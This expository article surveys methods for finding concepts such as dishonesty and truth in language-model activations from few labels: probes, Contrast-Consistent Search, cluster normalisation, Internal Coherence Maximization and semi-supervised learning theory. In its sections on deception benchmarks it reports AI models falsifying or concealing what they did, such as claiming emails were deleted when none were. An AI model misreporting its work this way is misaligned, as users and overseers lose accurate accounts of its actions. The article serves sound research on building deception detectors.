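# Finding safety-relevant concepts in neural network activations with few labels

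## Finding a concept in activations when labels are few

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text using a stack of layers. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes one vector (an ordered list of numbers), called an activation, for every token and passes these vectors to the next layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

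Activations contain information that may not appear in the model's output. Researchers in AI safety want to read some of it directly, such as whether a statement is false, whether the model is being dishonest about its own work, or whether it represents its situation as a test. The standard method needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, but people can often supply only a handful for these concepts. Unlabelled activations are much easier to get, since running any text through the model produces them. This section covers how far they can make up for the missing labels, starting with the easy case, in which labels are plentiful.

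### Directions and probes

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A concept lies along a direction in that space if some vector $w$ gives higher scores to activations where the concept is present than to activations where it is absent. The score for an activation $x$ is the projection $w \cdot x$, computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. A given concept may not have such a direction. People find out by training a probe, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's internal activations. If the probe is linear, its weights are the vector $w$.

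Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, applied the procedure to four concepts, including ambition. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts from a common sentence template, one expressing ambition ("I aim to reach a million followers this year") and one not ("I need the followers to see this"). A prompted classifier then labelled every text again, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose texts received opposite labels. That left 11,854 examples for ambition. They ran each one through Llama-3-8B and took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. They trained the probe on 70% of the examples, adjusting its weights until it gave high scores to positives and low scores to negatives, and tested it on a separate 20%. At every layer after the initial embedding layer, the probe's test accuracy was well above the 50% expected from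 guessing.

Accuracy is a poor measure when positives are rare, because a probe that always outputs "absent" is then nearly always right. The usual substitute is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) prefer AUROC in *Beyond Liars' Bench* because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but they acknowledge that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance under such a limit. The threshold is set so that, say, 1% of negatives score above it, and recall is the share of positives that score above it.

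A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few positives at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had nine models carry out chores in simulated applications such as email and shopping, under pressures such as a threat or a broken tool. It then compared each model's report to the user with the log of what the model had done. Its probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative runs, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only seven of the positives (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at a rate of 2% and all of them at 5%.

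Even the 1% false-positive rate makes the probe look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues set that rate per turn of the conversation but counted recall per run, and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns, so an honest run has more than one chance to trigger a false alarm. The runs also came from Gemini models, whose activations outsiders cannot see, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The probe therefore reads one model's representation of another model's report. This may be enough to catch false reports, but it is weak evidence about the internals of the model that wrote them.

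### Why labels for dishonesty are scarce

The most obvious reason labels are few is that the behavior is rare. In *AgentDecept*, an automated judge found deception in 7 of 405 runs of GPT-6 Astra and in none of 472 runs of Claude Opus 5. It found deception in 114 of 459 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but some kinds of deception were much more common than others. Zhang and colleagues distinguish falsification (a claim that the log contradicts), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). Across all nine models, the judge chose equivocation in only 2 of the 4,080 runs with a clear verdict. Two positives are too few to train a probe in the ordinary way, so the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write synthetic dialogues to make up for the shortage of equivocation and concealment. Whether synthetic deception looks the same in activations as real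 deception is an open question.

A model may also hide what a researcher wants to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a model that is lying may keep up the lie when questioned again in other words. Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. These labels are fairly reliable when the model states a plan to deceive, but a labeller who relies on them will mark any deception that the model does not write down as honest.

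Some answers are beyond human judgement. Sharkey and colleagues mention predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which AI systems can do but people cannot do unaided. If a model gave a false answer to such a question, a person with no independent way to check it could not label it.

A conceptual problem underlies these practical ones, because "dishonest" can mean several things. In one *AgentDecept* run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. According to the log, that statement is false. But the model may not have believed it was false, since a model can lose track of its own failures. Even if it did, it may not have made the claim in order to deceive the user.

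These properties don't always occur together. A model asked about events after its training data ends may say something false without believing that it is false. In role-play, a model may say something it believes is false without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which it plays a guard who must tell the President whether secret documents are safe. It lied, but it also described the guard's ramrod posture and steady voice as a novelist might, which suggests that it took the prompt for fiction and had nobody to deceive. A report can also mislead without saying anything false, by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a user about the songs it had added to a playlist but didn't mention that it had given up on removing songs.

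Belief is hard to label because prompts can shift it. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think it is more accurate to say that the prompt changed Gemini's belief than that Gemini was lying. Intent is even harder to label, because one must know what the model would have done if its listener had believed something else. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may have a plan for its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens doors, and only further experiments could distinguish the two. Each confident label for intent may therefore require a small investigation. AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether anyone can separate the representation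 of an intent to deceive from that of truthfulness at all.

In the most clear-cut examples, which a careful person would label first, the statement is false, the model believes it is false, and the model intends to deceive. All three definitions give these examples the same labels, so fitting a probe to them can't show which definition it has learned.

### The task, and what ten labels leave open

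Stated exactly, the task is this. There are $n$ labelled activations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and $y_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. There are also $N$ unlabelled activations, with $N$ much larger than $n$. The aim is a function $s$ that assigns each activation a score and ranks new positives above new negatives, that is, one for which

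$$P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

is as high as possible when $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ are a positive and a negative from outside the labelled set. Ties aside, this probability is the AUROC. For a linear probe $s(x) = w \cdot x$, and the whole problem is to choose $w$. A typical hard case has $n = 10$, $d = 4{,}096$ and $N$ in the tens of thousands or more.

Why not just fit a probe to the ten? Because the fit always succeeds. The relevant mathematics is a count that carries the name of Thomas Cover, who proved a version of it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964). Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and suppose they are in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). There are $2^n$ ways of labelling the points positive or negative. The number of these labellings that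 some flat boundary through the origin can separate is

$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. When a new point is added to $n$ old ones, each labelling of the old points becomes two if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$, and repeating the step gives the formula.

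When $n$ is no larger than $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{n-1}$, so $C(n,d) = 2^n$. For ten points in 4,096 dimensions, this means a linear probe can fit all 1,024 possible labellings. This also follows from linear algebra, because ten independent equations $w \cdot x_i = \pm 1$ in 4,096 unknowns have a solution for any choice of signs, with 4,086 degrees of freedom left over. A probe would fit labels chosen by coin toss as perfectly as labels for dishonesty, so a perfect fit on the ten examples is no evidence that the probe has found dishonesty.

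Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data classify it differently. With ten labels, every new activation that is not a weighted sum of the labelled ones is ambiguous. For a labelling chosen at random from the separable ones, the chance that a new point is ambiguous is $C(n, d-1)/C(n, d)$. When $d = 4{,}096$, this chance is still about 98% at 8,192 labels and falls to about 10% only near 45,000.

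Abdelwahab and colleagues got good probes from about 8,300 training examples, so the number of examples cannot be the only thing that matters. Cover noted that his analysis left out the tendency of examples in one category to cluster and of training procedures to put the boundary midway between categories. Labels for real concepts are also not random, and a rule such as subtracting the average negative example from the average positive one can do well on ten examples if the concept accounts for most of the difference between the positive and negative examples. But the result then depends on that assumption, which ten labels are too few to check.

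General position is another idealisation. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that it usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and that the number of labellings a boundary can separate then depends on how many dimensions the data span. If ten activations spanned only three dimensions, and were otherwise in general position there, a boundary could separate just 92 of the 1,024 labellings, so a perfect fit would be somewhat informative. Real activations do have some low-dimensional structure. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed theirs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and probes with fewer than 80 weights still had good accuracy. They computed those directions from the sentence templates without any concept labels, so unlabelled data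 narrowed the search a little. But ten points in general position are as easy to separate in 80 dimensions as in 4,096, and getting below ten dimensions without losing the concept requires some knowledge of where it lies.

### Decodable, salient, causal

What unlabelled activations can contribute depends on three properties of a concept that are easy to run together.

A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations on new examples, regardless of how many labels it took to find the probe's direction. Ambition is decodable in Llama-3-8B.

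A concept is salient if it dominates the statistic that a search without labels optimises, such as variance, so that the search finds it early. If half the texts in a pool are in French and half in English, the direction along which the activations vary most may well separate the languages. One label from each side would then be enough to name it. Salience depends on the pool as well as the model. If only one text in a thousand were in French, the search might never find that direction.

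A concept is causal if changing its representation changes the model's output. If shifting an activation along the direction for dishonesty turned the false report about deleted emails into an admission of failure, that direction would be causal for the report. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can decode a concept from activations that have no causal connection to the output, so they would use probes only to generate hypotheses about what the network uses.

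For a decodable concept, salience and causal use can combine in four ways. The examples in the table are imaginary.

| | Causal | Not causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Salient** | Language, in a pool half French and half English; shifting the activation changes the language of the reply | Page layout, in a pool half tables and half prose; shifting the activation leaves the reply as it was |
| **Not salient** | Dishonesty in one report out of fifty; shifting the activation makes the report accurate | Dishonesty in one report out of fifty, read from a trace that no later layer uses |

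If a concept is salient, a search without labels can find its direction, and the few labels are needed only to pick it from a short list. If the concept is causal, a researcher can test a candidate direction by intervening on it and watching the output, which requires no more labelled activations. If the concept is neither, a probe trained on thousands of labels would still find it, but with ten labels a researcher has to get the direction from an additional assumption or from labels that are easier to collect but less reliable.

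## Salience and what a search without labels finds

A concept's salience depends on the search as well as on the pool and the model. Searches without labels use different criteria, so one can find a concept that another misses.

For principal component analysis (PCA), the salience of a direction $v$ of length 1 is the share of the pool's total variance that lies along it,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v\cdot x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}(x_j)},$$

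where $x_j$ is the $j$-th number in the activation. Other searches rely on a rule of logic, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For them a concept is salient if a probe along its direction can easily satisfy the rule. A newer approach relies on the language model's own predictions. The model sees the labels of all examples but one and guesses the missing label, and a concept is salient if the guesses are good.

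These measures can disagree completely. The table gives invented numbers for a pool of yes-no questions, each of which appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The activations vary along only three directions. One encodes layout (whether a blank line precedes the question), another encodes truth (whether the answer is correct), and the third encodes a letter code (whether the answer matches an arbitrary rule that assigns "Yes" to questions with an even number of letters and "No" to the rest).

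| Concept | Score of an activation | Share of variance | Question pairs with opposite scores | Labels the model guesses correctly from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | +3 or −3 | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| Truth | +1 or −1 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Letter code | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.1% | 100% | 50% |

Layout ranks first by variance, the letter code by the logical rule, and truth by the model's guesses. The letter code is faint, but it still does well under the rule because a probe can multiply a small score by a large weight.

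### Contrast-Consistent Search

Most work on the logical rule goes back to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed CCS as a way to find out what a model knows without using labels or relying on the model's answers.

It starts from contrast pairs. Each yes-no question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, written $x_i^+$ for the "Yes" text of question $i$ and $x_i^-$ for the "No" text.

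The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation $\mu^+$ from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation $\mu^-$ from every "No" activation:

$$\tilde{x}_i^+ = x_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{x}_i^- = x_i^- - \mu^-.$$

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, $p_i^{+} = \sigma(w\cdot\tilde{x}_i^{+} + b)$, and likewise for $p_i^-$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into that range. The hope is that $p_i^+$ will be the probability that "Yes" is correct and $p_i^-$ the probability that "No" is correct. No label enters the training. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over the $N$ pairs:

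$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\underbrace{\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p_i^+,\,p_i^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big).$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always outputs 0.5. The confidence term rules this out, because it is zero only if one of the two outputs is 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give 1.45. A probe that reads only layout gives both members of a pair the same output $p$, so its loss is $5p^2 - 4p + 1$, which is never below 0.2. Minimizing the CCS loss therefore does not favor layout, however much variance layout has.

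After training, the probe's answer to question $i$ is the average of $p_i^+$ and $1-p_i^-$, and a threshold of 0.5 splits the questions into two groups. The loss doesn't determine which group is "Yes", because replacing every output $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the consistency term unchanged, and the confidence term too if the two outputs add up to 1. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and reported the better accuracy. They also suggested a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so a statement that asserts both is also false. The group that statement falls into is therefore the "No" group.

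One labelled question is a simpler way to choose the sign, provided the groups are accurate. If the split is right on 71% of questions, using a single random label gives the wrong sign 29% of the time. Using a majority vote among nine labels reduces that to about 9%.

Burns and colleagues found a split of about that accuracy. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. (They left a sixth model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets.) They also tried to mislead the models with a prefix of absurd answers, one of which placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the absurd prefix may have just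 confused the model. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying, so the result does not establish that knowledge survives behind false output.

They also tried a simpler variant without the loss. It takes the difference $\tilde{x}_i^+ - \tilde{x}_i^-$ for every pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and splits the questions by whether their projection onto it is above or below zero. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one point below CCS, so most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the pairs. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels what they share, including layout and subject matter, which raises the share of variance that truth accounts for. A person who builds contrast pairs has therefore already given the search much information about the wanted concept.

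Why do the two methods come out so close? Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, answer with a line of algebra. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of the two normalised activations onto some direction. Both average zero over the pool, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the projections are large, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the projections have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance in the differences therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, though a low loss does not require high variance, as the letter code showed. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) hypothesizes that CCS looks for high *relative* contrast consistency. This can be measured by a ratio of variances, which can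 rank a faint direction above a strong one.

### Other features that minimise the loss

The argument for CCS had two premises. First, a model that has knowledge probably represents it as probabilities that obey the laws of probability. Second, few other features in the model obey those laws. It followed that a probe whose outputs obey them has probably found knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed the second premise in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, first with a proof and then with experiments.

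Let $h$ be any rule that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as the letter code, and consider a probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text. The consistency term is $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min(h, 1-h)^2$, which is also 0 because $h$ is either 0 or 1. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer to each question is $h$.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any trained probe and any rule $g$, we can replace both outputs $p$ by $1-p$ on every question where the probe and $g$ disagree. The new probe classifies every question as $g$ does and has the same loss. The proof requires a slightly corrected confidence term that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. So for every probe that tracks knowledge, there is a probe with the same loss that tracks any other feature we choose.

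As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that a linear probe on real activations can compute an arbitrary rule, or that training would find it. Cover's count partly addresses the first point. With 600 pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, there are fewer activations than dimensions. If the only linear dependencies among them come from the normalisation, a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for every split of the questions except the one that puts them all in the same group. The training procedure then determines which of these probes is found. Variance again affects the result, because gradient descent from small random weights makes faster progress along directions with large scores. The letter code can reach a lower loss than truth, but it needs weights ten times as large to give equally confident outputs.

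Farquhar and colleagues planted distractions and checked what the searches found. They used three language models, including Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They tested CCS, PCA on the pair differences, and k-means, which sorts points into clusters around averages. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment the models read film reviews, and each contrast pair called the review "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance (50%) for all the unsupervised methods. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results, and a substantial number of its 50 probes separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

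Laurito and colleagues explain how information about the word can survive subtraction, even though both members of a pair end in the same word. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activation by a vector $a$ when the text ends in "Banana" and by a slightly different vector $b$ when it ends in "Shed". Normalisation removes the average shift, $(a+b)/2$, which leaves $(a-b)/2$ in every "Banana" pair and the opposite vector in every "Shed" pair, so the differences still reveal the word. This only requires the model to represent some combination of the word and the proposed answer.

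Farquhar and colleagues more or less concede that real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of half their texts, so their next experiment used a more natural distraction. They added to each review a randomly chosen opinion of it from Alice, a character described in the prompt as an expert. The searches then mostly found Alice's opinion and missed the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough on Chinchilla and T5-11B. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected, so for that model the researchers had Alice repeat her opinion several times.

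The probes may not have tracked what Alice thought. Farquhar and colleagues note that the feature might only register whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match. Both readings give the same labels throughout the data, so the data can't show which is correct.

Another experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the right topic for a text from two options, and Alice answered the worked examples correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for those texts and did well on the rest, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The searches therefore often disagreed on the same activations of a real model, as they did in the imaginary table. The effect didn't appear on the instruction-trained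 T5.

In T5-11B, the topic of a text also looks decodable but not salient. Every unsupervised method scored around chance on the topic task, whether or not the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed", although a probe trained on labels could solve it. They measured that probe on its own training data, where a good fit can be easy to get. But Burns and colleagues' labelled probes for the same model averaged 84.6% on held-out questions across ten datasets, including this one, so the topic probably is decodable.

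Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. A capable model can represent what other people believe, since this helps it predict what they write. Those beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge, so adding more consistency rules wouldn't exclude them. Burns had argued earlier that a model probably has only a few such truth-like features, so one could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, one for each political group, superstition or famous person whose views appear in text. Neither side counted these features, though their number matters for choosing among them with a few labels.

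### Cluster normalisation as a reply

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before the search. They average the two activations in each contrast pair. Truth should largely cancel in this average, because one member of the pair is true and the other false, but a distraction that both members contain remains. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by their averages, and the researchers normalise each cluster separately. If the clusters are "Banana" and "Shed", this subtracts $a$ from the first group's differences and $b$ from the second's, which removes the word's effect. Any search method can then be run on the result.

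On Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, the results were as follows. All figures are accuracies against the correct answers.

| Distraction | Search | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA on differences | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
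| Alice's stated opinion | PCA on differences | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

This is a real improvement, but the results still fall short of the labelled probe in every row, and PCA gained almost nothing when Alice stated her opinion. The method also works only if the distraction forms clusters. A distraction that reverses within each pair, as truth does, would cancel in the averages, and the method would miss it.

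The replication was only partial. Most CCS probes fell to chance accuracy on Mistral-7B when Alice gave her opinion, but only a few of them predicted that opinion. Other models showed the distraction more often, though less strongly than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried.

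Cluster normalisation did not reduce the effect of prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims, many of them common misconceptions, PCA on the differences scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 when the prompt added an instruction to take claims literally and avoid popular myths. Cluster normalisation changed neither score. A probe trained on labels scored 0.81 with either prompt, so the instruction made truth more salient but no easier to decode. Choosing a better prompt can therefore help, but without labels there would have been no way to tell which prompt was better.

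These experiments are old, and their exact accuracies are a poor guide to current models, but the theorems don't depend on the model. CCS is still in use. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) trained CCS probes on 16 models of up to 9 billion parameters to check whether the scores for a harmful statement and its safe counterpart are consistent with each other.

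### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that too many features satisfy simple logical constraints. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), combines some of these constraints with the model's own predictions. ICM searches for a set of labels without using the activations, whereas CCS searches for a direction in activation space. A probe can then be trained on ICM's labels to find a direction.

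Let $D$ be a set of texts $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. ICM tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_{i}\log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) \;-\; I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to one label after reading all the other labelled texts in its prompt. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled "True". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between predictability and contradictions. Without $I(D)$, the search can end up giving every text the same label, because the model can predict identical labels very well. When Wen and colleagues removed $I(D)$, this nearly always happened on a task that compared two chatbot replies, but rarely on questions about common misconceptions.

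Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, since 2,000 texts with two possible labels have $2^{2000}$ of them. ICM builds up one set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few texts, typically eight.
2. It picks another text, or returns to one that already has a label, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives for the two texts involved and keeps the best.
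4. If $U$ has gone up, the change stands. If $U$ has gone down by an amount $\Delta$, the change stands with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, the search keeps a change that lowers $U$ by 5 about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. In a trial on 128 texts, the search needed between two and four steps per text, depending on the task.

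Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced and tested it on new examples. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 63.0 |
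| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's labels) | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | not reported |

On the last task, human annotators scored only 60%, so the model's labels captured something that people couldn't have labelled well. The comparison with CCS is not entirely even, because CCS fits a linear probe to a frozen model while ICM's labels were used for fine-tuning. Still, the gaps of 10 to 28 points are large, and the CCS figures already use the best layer and the better sign.

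Wen and colleagues say the results at first seemed too good to be true. They reran the search on files with the labels deleted, and one team member replicated the findings with separate code. The benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training, though the untuned models scored close to chance on them. As a larger test, the team used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it matched a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

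ICM starts from random labels, but it uses more than unlabelled text. Each prompt ends with a phrase such as "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False", words whose meanings the model has already learned. This probably also explains why the sign is less of a problem than in CCS. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconception questions fell only moderately. The wording partly replaces labelled examples, but only for concepts that the model associates with the words.

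The labels also reflect the model's version of the concept. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these did worse than models prompted with ICM's labels. This means ICM's errors weren't random, and they probably followed the model's own concept of what was true or helpful. That is an advantage on a benchmark, but it is a reason for care with a concept like dishonesty, because a model with a lenient concept of honesty would produce coherent labels that are all wrong in the same direction.

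Competing features can still mislead methods of this kind. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that every method it tested lost accuracy when the data contained highly salient features other than truth.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail, based on an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the word "sun", and that poem was always the preferred one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than chance.

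Whether a poem contains the word "sun" is about as decodable as a concept can be, since the word is there in the text. The right labels would also be easy to predict from one another once the model had noticed the rule. But nothing in the task indicated that the word mattered, and a search that starts from eight random labels is far more likely to move towards what the model already associates with a better poem. A person who knew the rule could have conveyed it with a few labelled pairs.

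## When unlabelled activations reveal a concept

A pool of unlabelled activations shows how activations are distributed, $P(x)$, whereas a probe estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that the concept is present given an activation. The pool can make up for missing labels only if $P(x)$ gives some information about $P(y \mid x)$. The theory of semi-supervised learning, most of which is older than large language models, studies what could link the two and how many labels the link can save.

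### What the pool is worth without a link

*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) analyses how much unlabelled data helps when nothing is known about how its distribution relates to the labels. In the simplest case, each example is a single number, and the concept is present when that number is at or below an unknown threshold. The semi-supervised algorithm knows the distribution $P(x)$ exactly, as if it had infinitely many unlabelled examples.

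An algorithm that has only labels can put the threshold at the highest labelled positive. With $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels, its error stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. An algorithm that is also given $P(x)$ can put the threshold between the highest labelled positive and the lowest labelled negative, so that half of the unlabelled examples in that gap fall on each side. This roughly halves the number of labels needed. For an error below 5% with 95% confidence, 60 labels are enough without the unlabelled examples and 37 with them.

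For small errors, no algorithm can reduce the number of labels needed by much more than this factor of two on any smooth distribution. The proof stretches the number line where examples are dense and shrinks it where they are sparse, which makes any smooth distribution uniform while a threshold remains a threshold. Two obvious clusters are therefore no more useful than an even spread if the threshold could be anywhere.

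Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for every type of classifier. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) describe something similar as a widely held belief, although their paper is titled *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*. The conjecture could still allow a large saving for probes, because the constant may depend on the type of classifier and so on the number of dimensions $d$. Under one strict version of the cluster condition below, Ben-David and colleagues limit the saving to a factor of order $d$, which is a very loose limit when $d$ is 4,096.

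### Clusters and gaps

The cluster condition requires activations in the same cluster to have the same label. If a pool is half French and half English, and each language forms a cluster, the condition holds for language. In Farquhar and colleagues' film reviews, it fails for sentiment because the "Banana" and "Shed" groups each contained both positive and negative reviews.

A few labels can expose such a mismatch. Suppose a concept is present in half the pool and is unrelated to the pool's two clusters. The labels of ten random examples would then match the clusters perfectly, with either cluster standing for the concept, only about once in 500 tries. A perfect match with clusters found without labels is therefore fairly good evidence that they are related to the concept, unlike a linear probe's perfect fit to ten labels.

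The low-density condition requires the decision boundary, where $P(y \mid x)$ crosses 0.5, to lie where activations are sparse. For two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves (Gaussians) with the same spread, the best threshold is halfway between the means. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the combined density at that threshold is about a quarter of its peak value. But if they are only two standard deviations apart, as in an example from Ben-David and colleagues, the curves merge into a single hump that peaks at the best threshold. An algorithm that avoids dense regions would then put the boundary almost anywhere else.

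Even a visible gap may not be the best place to separate two groups. In another of their examples, the means are four units apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The two groups' error rates add up to about 0.17 at the best threshold and 0.21 at the least dense point.

Rare concepts are harder to find. If positives make up 1% of the pool and their mean along the concept's direction is four standard deviations from that of the negatives, the density falls steadily from the negatives' peak, with no dip. A probe along this direction would still have an AUROC of 0.998. A concept can therefore be almost perfectly decodable without leaving a gap in the density, even along the right direction.

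### Whether the concept produces the data

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed a condition on how the data arose. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the two possibilities as assignments:

$$x := f(y, \text{noise}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad y := f(x, \text{noise}).$$

On the left, the concept produces the data. Someone intends to write a 7, and the intention leads to an image of a 7. On the right, the data produce the concept, as when a cell's machinery splices a gene according to its sequence. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism is independent of what goes into it. The splicing machinery works in the same way whichever sequences it meets, so a larger collection of sequences reveals nothing about how it works, and unlabelled data are useless. If the concept produces the data,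 $P(x)$ is a mixture of what each value of the concept produces, and the pool may reveal the parts. (They call the left case "anticausal" and the right one "causal". This has nothing to do with whether a concept is causal for a model's output.)

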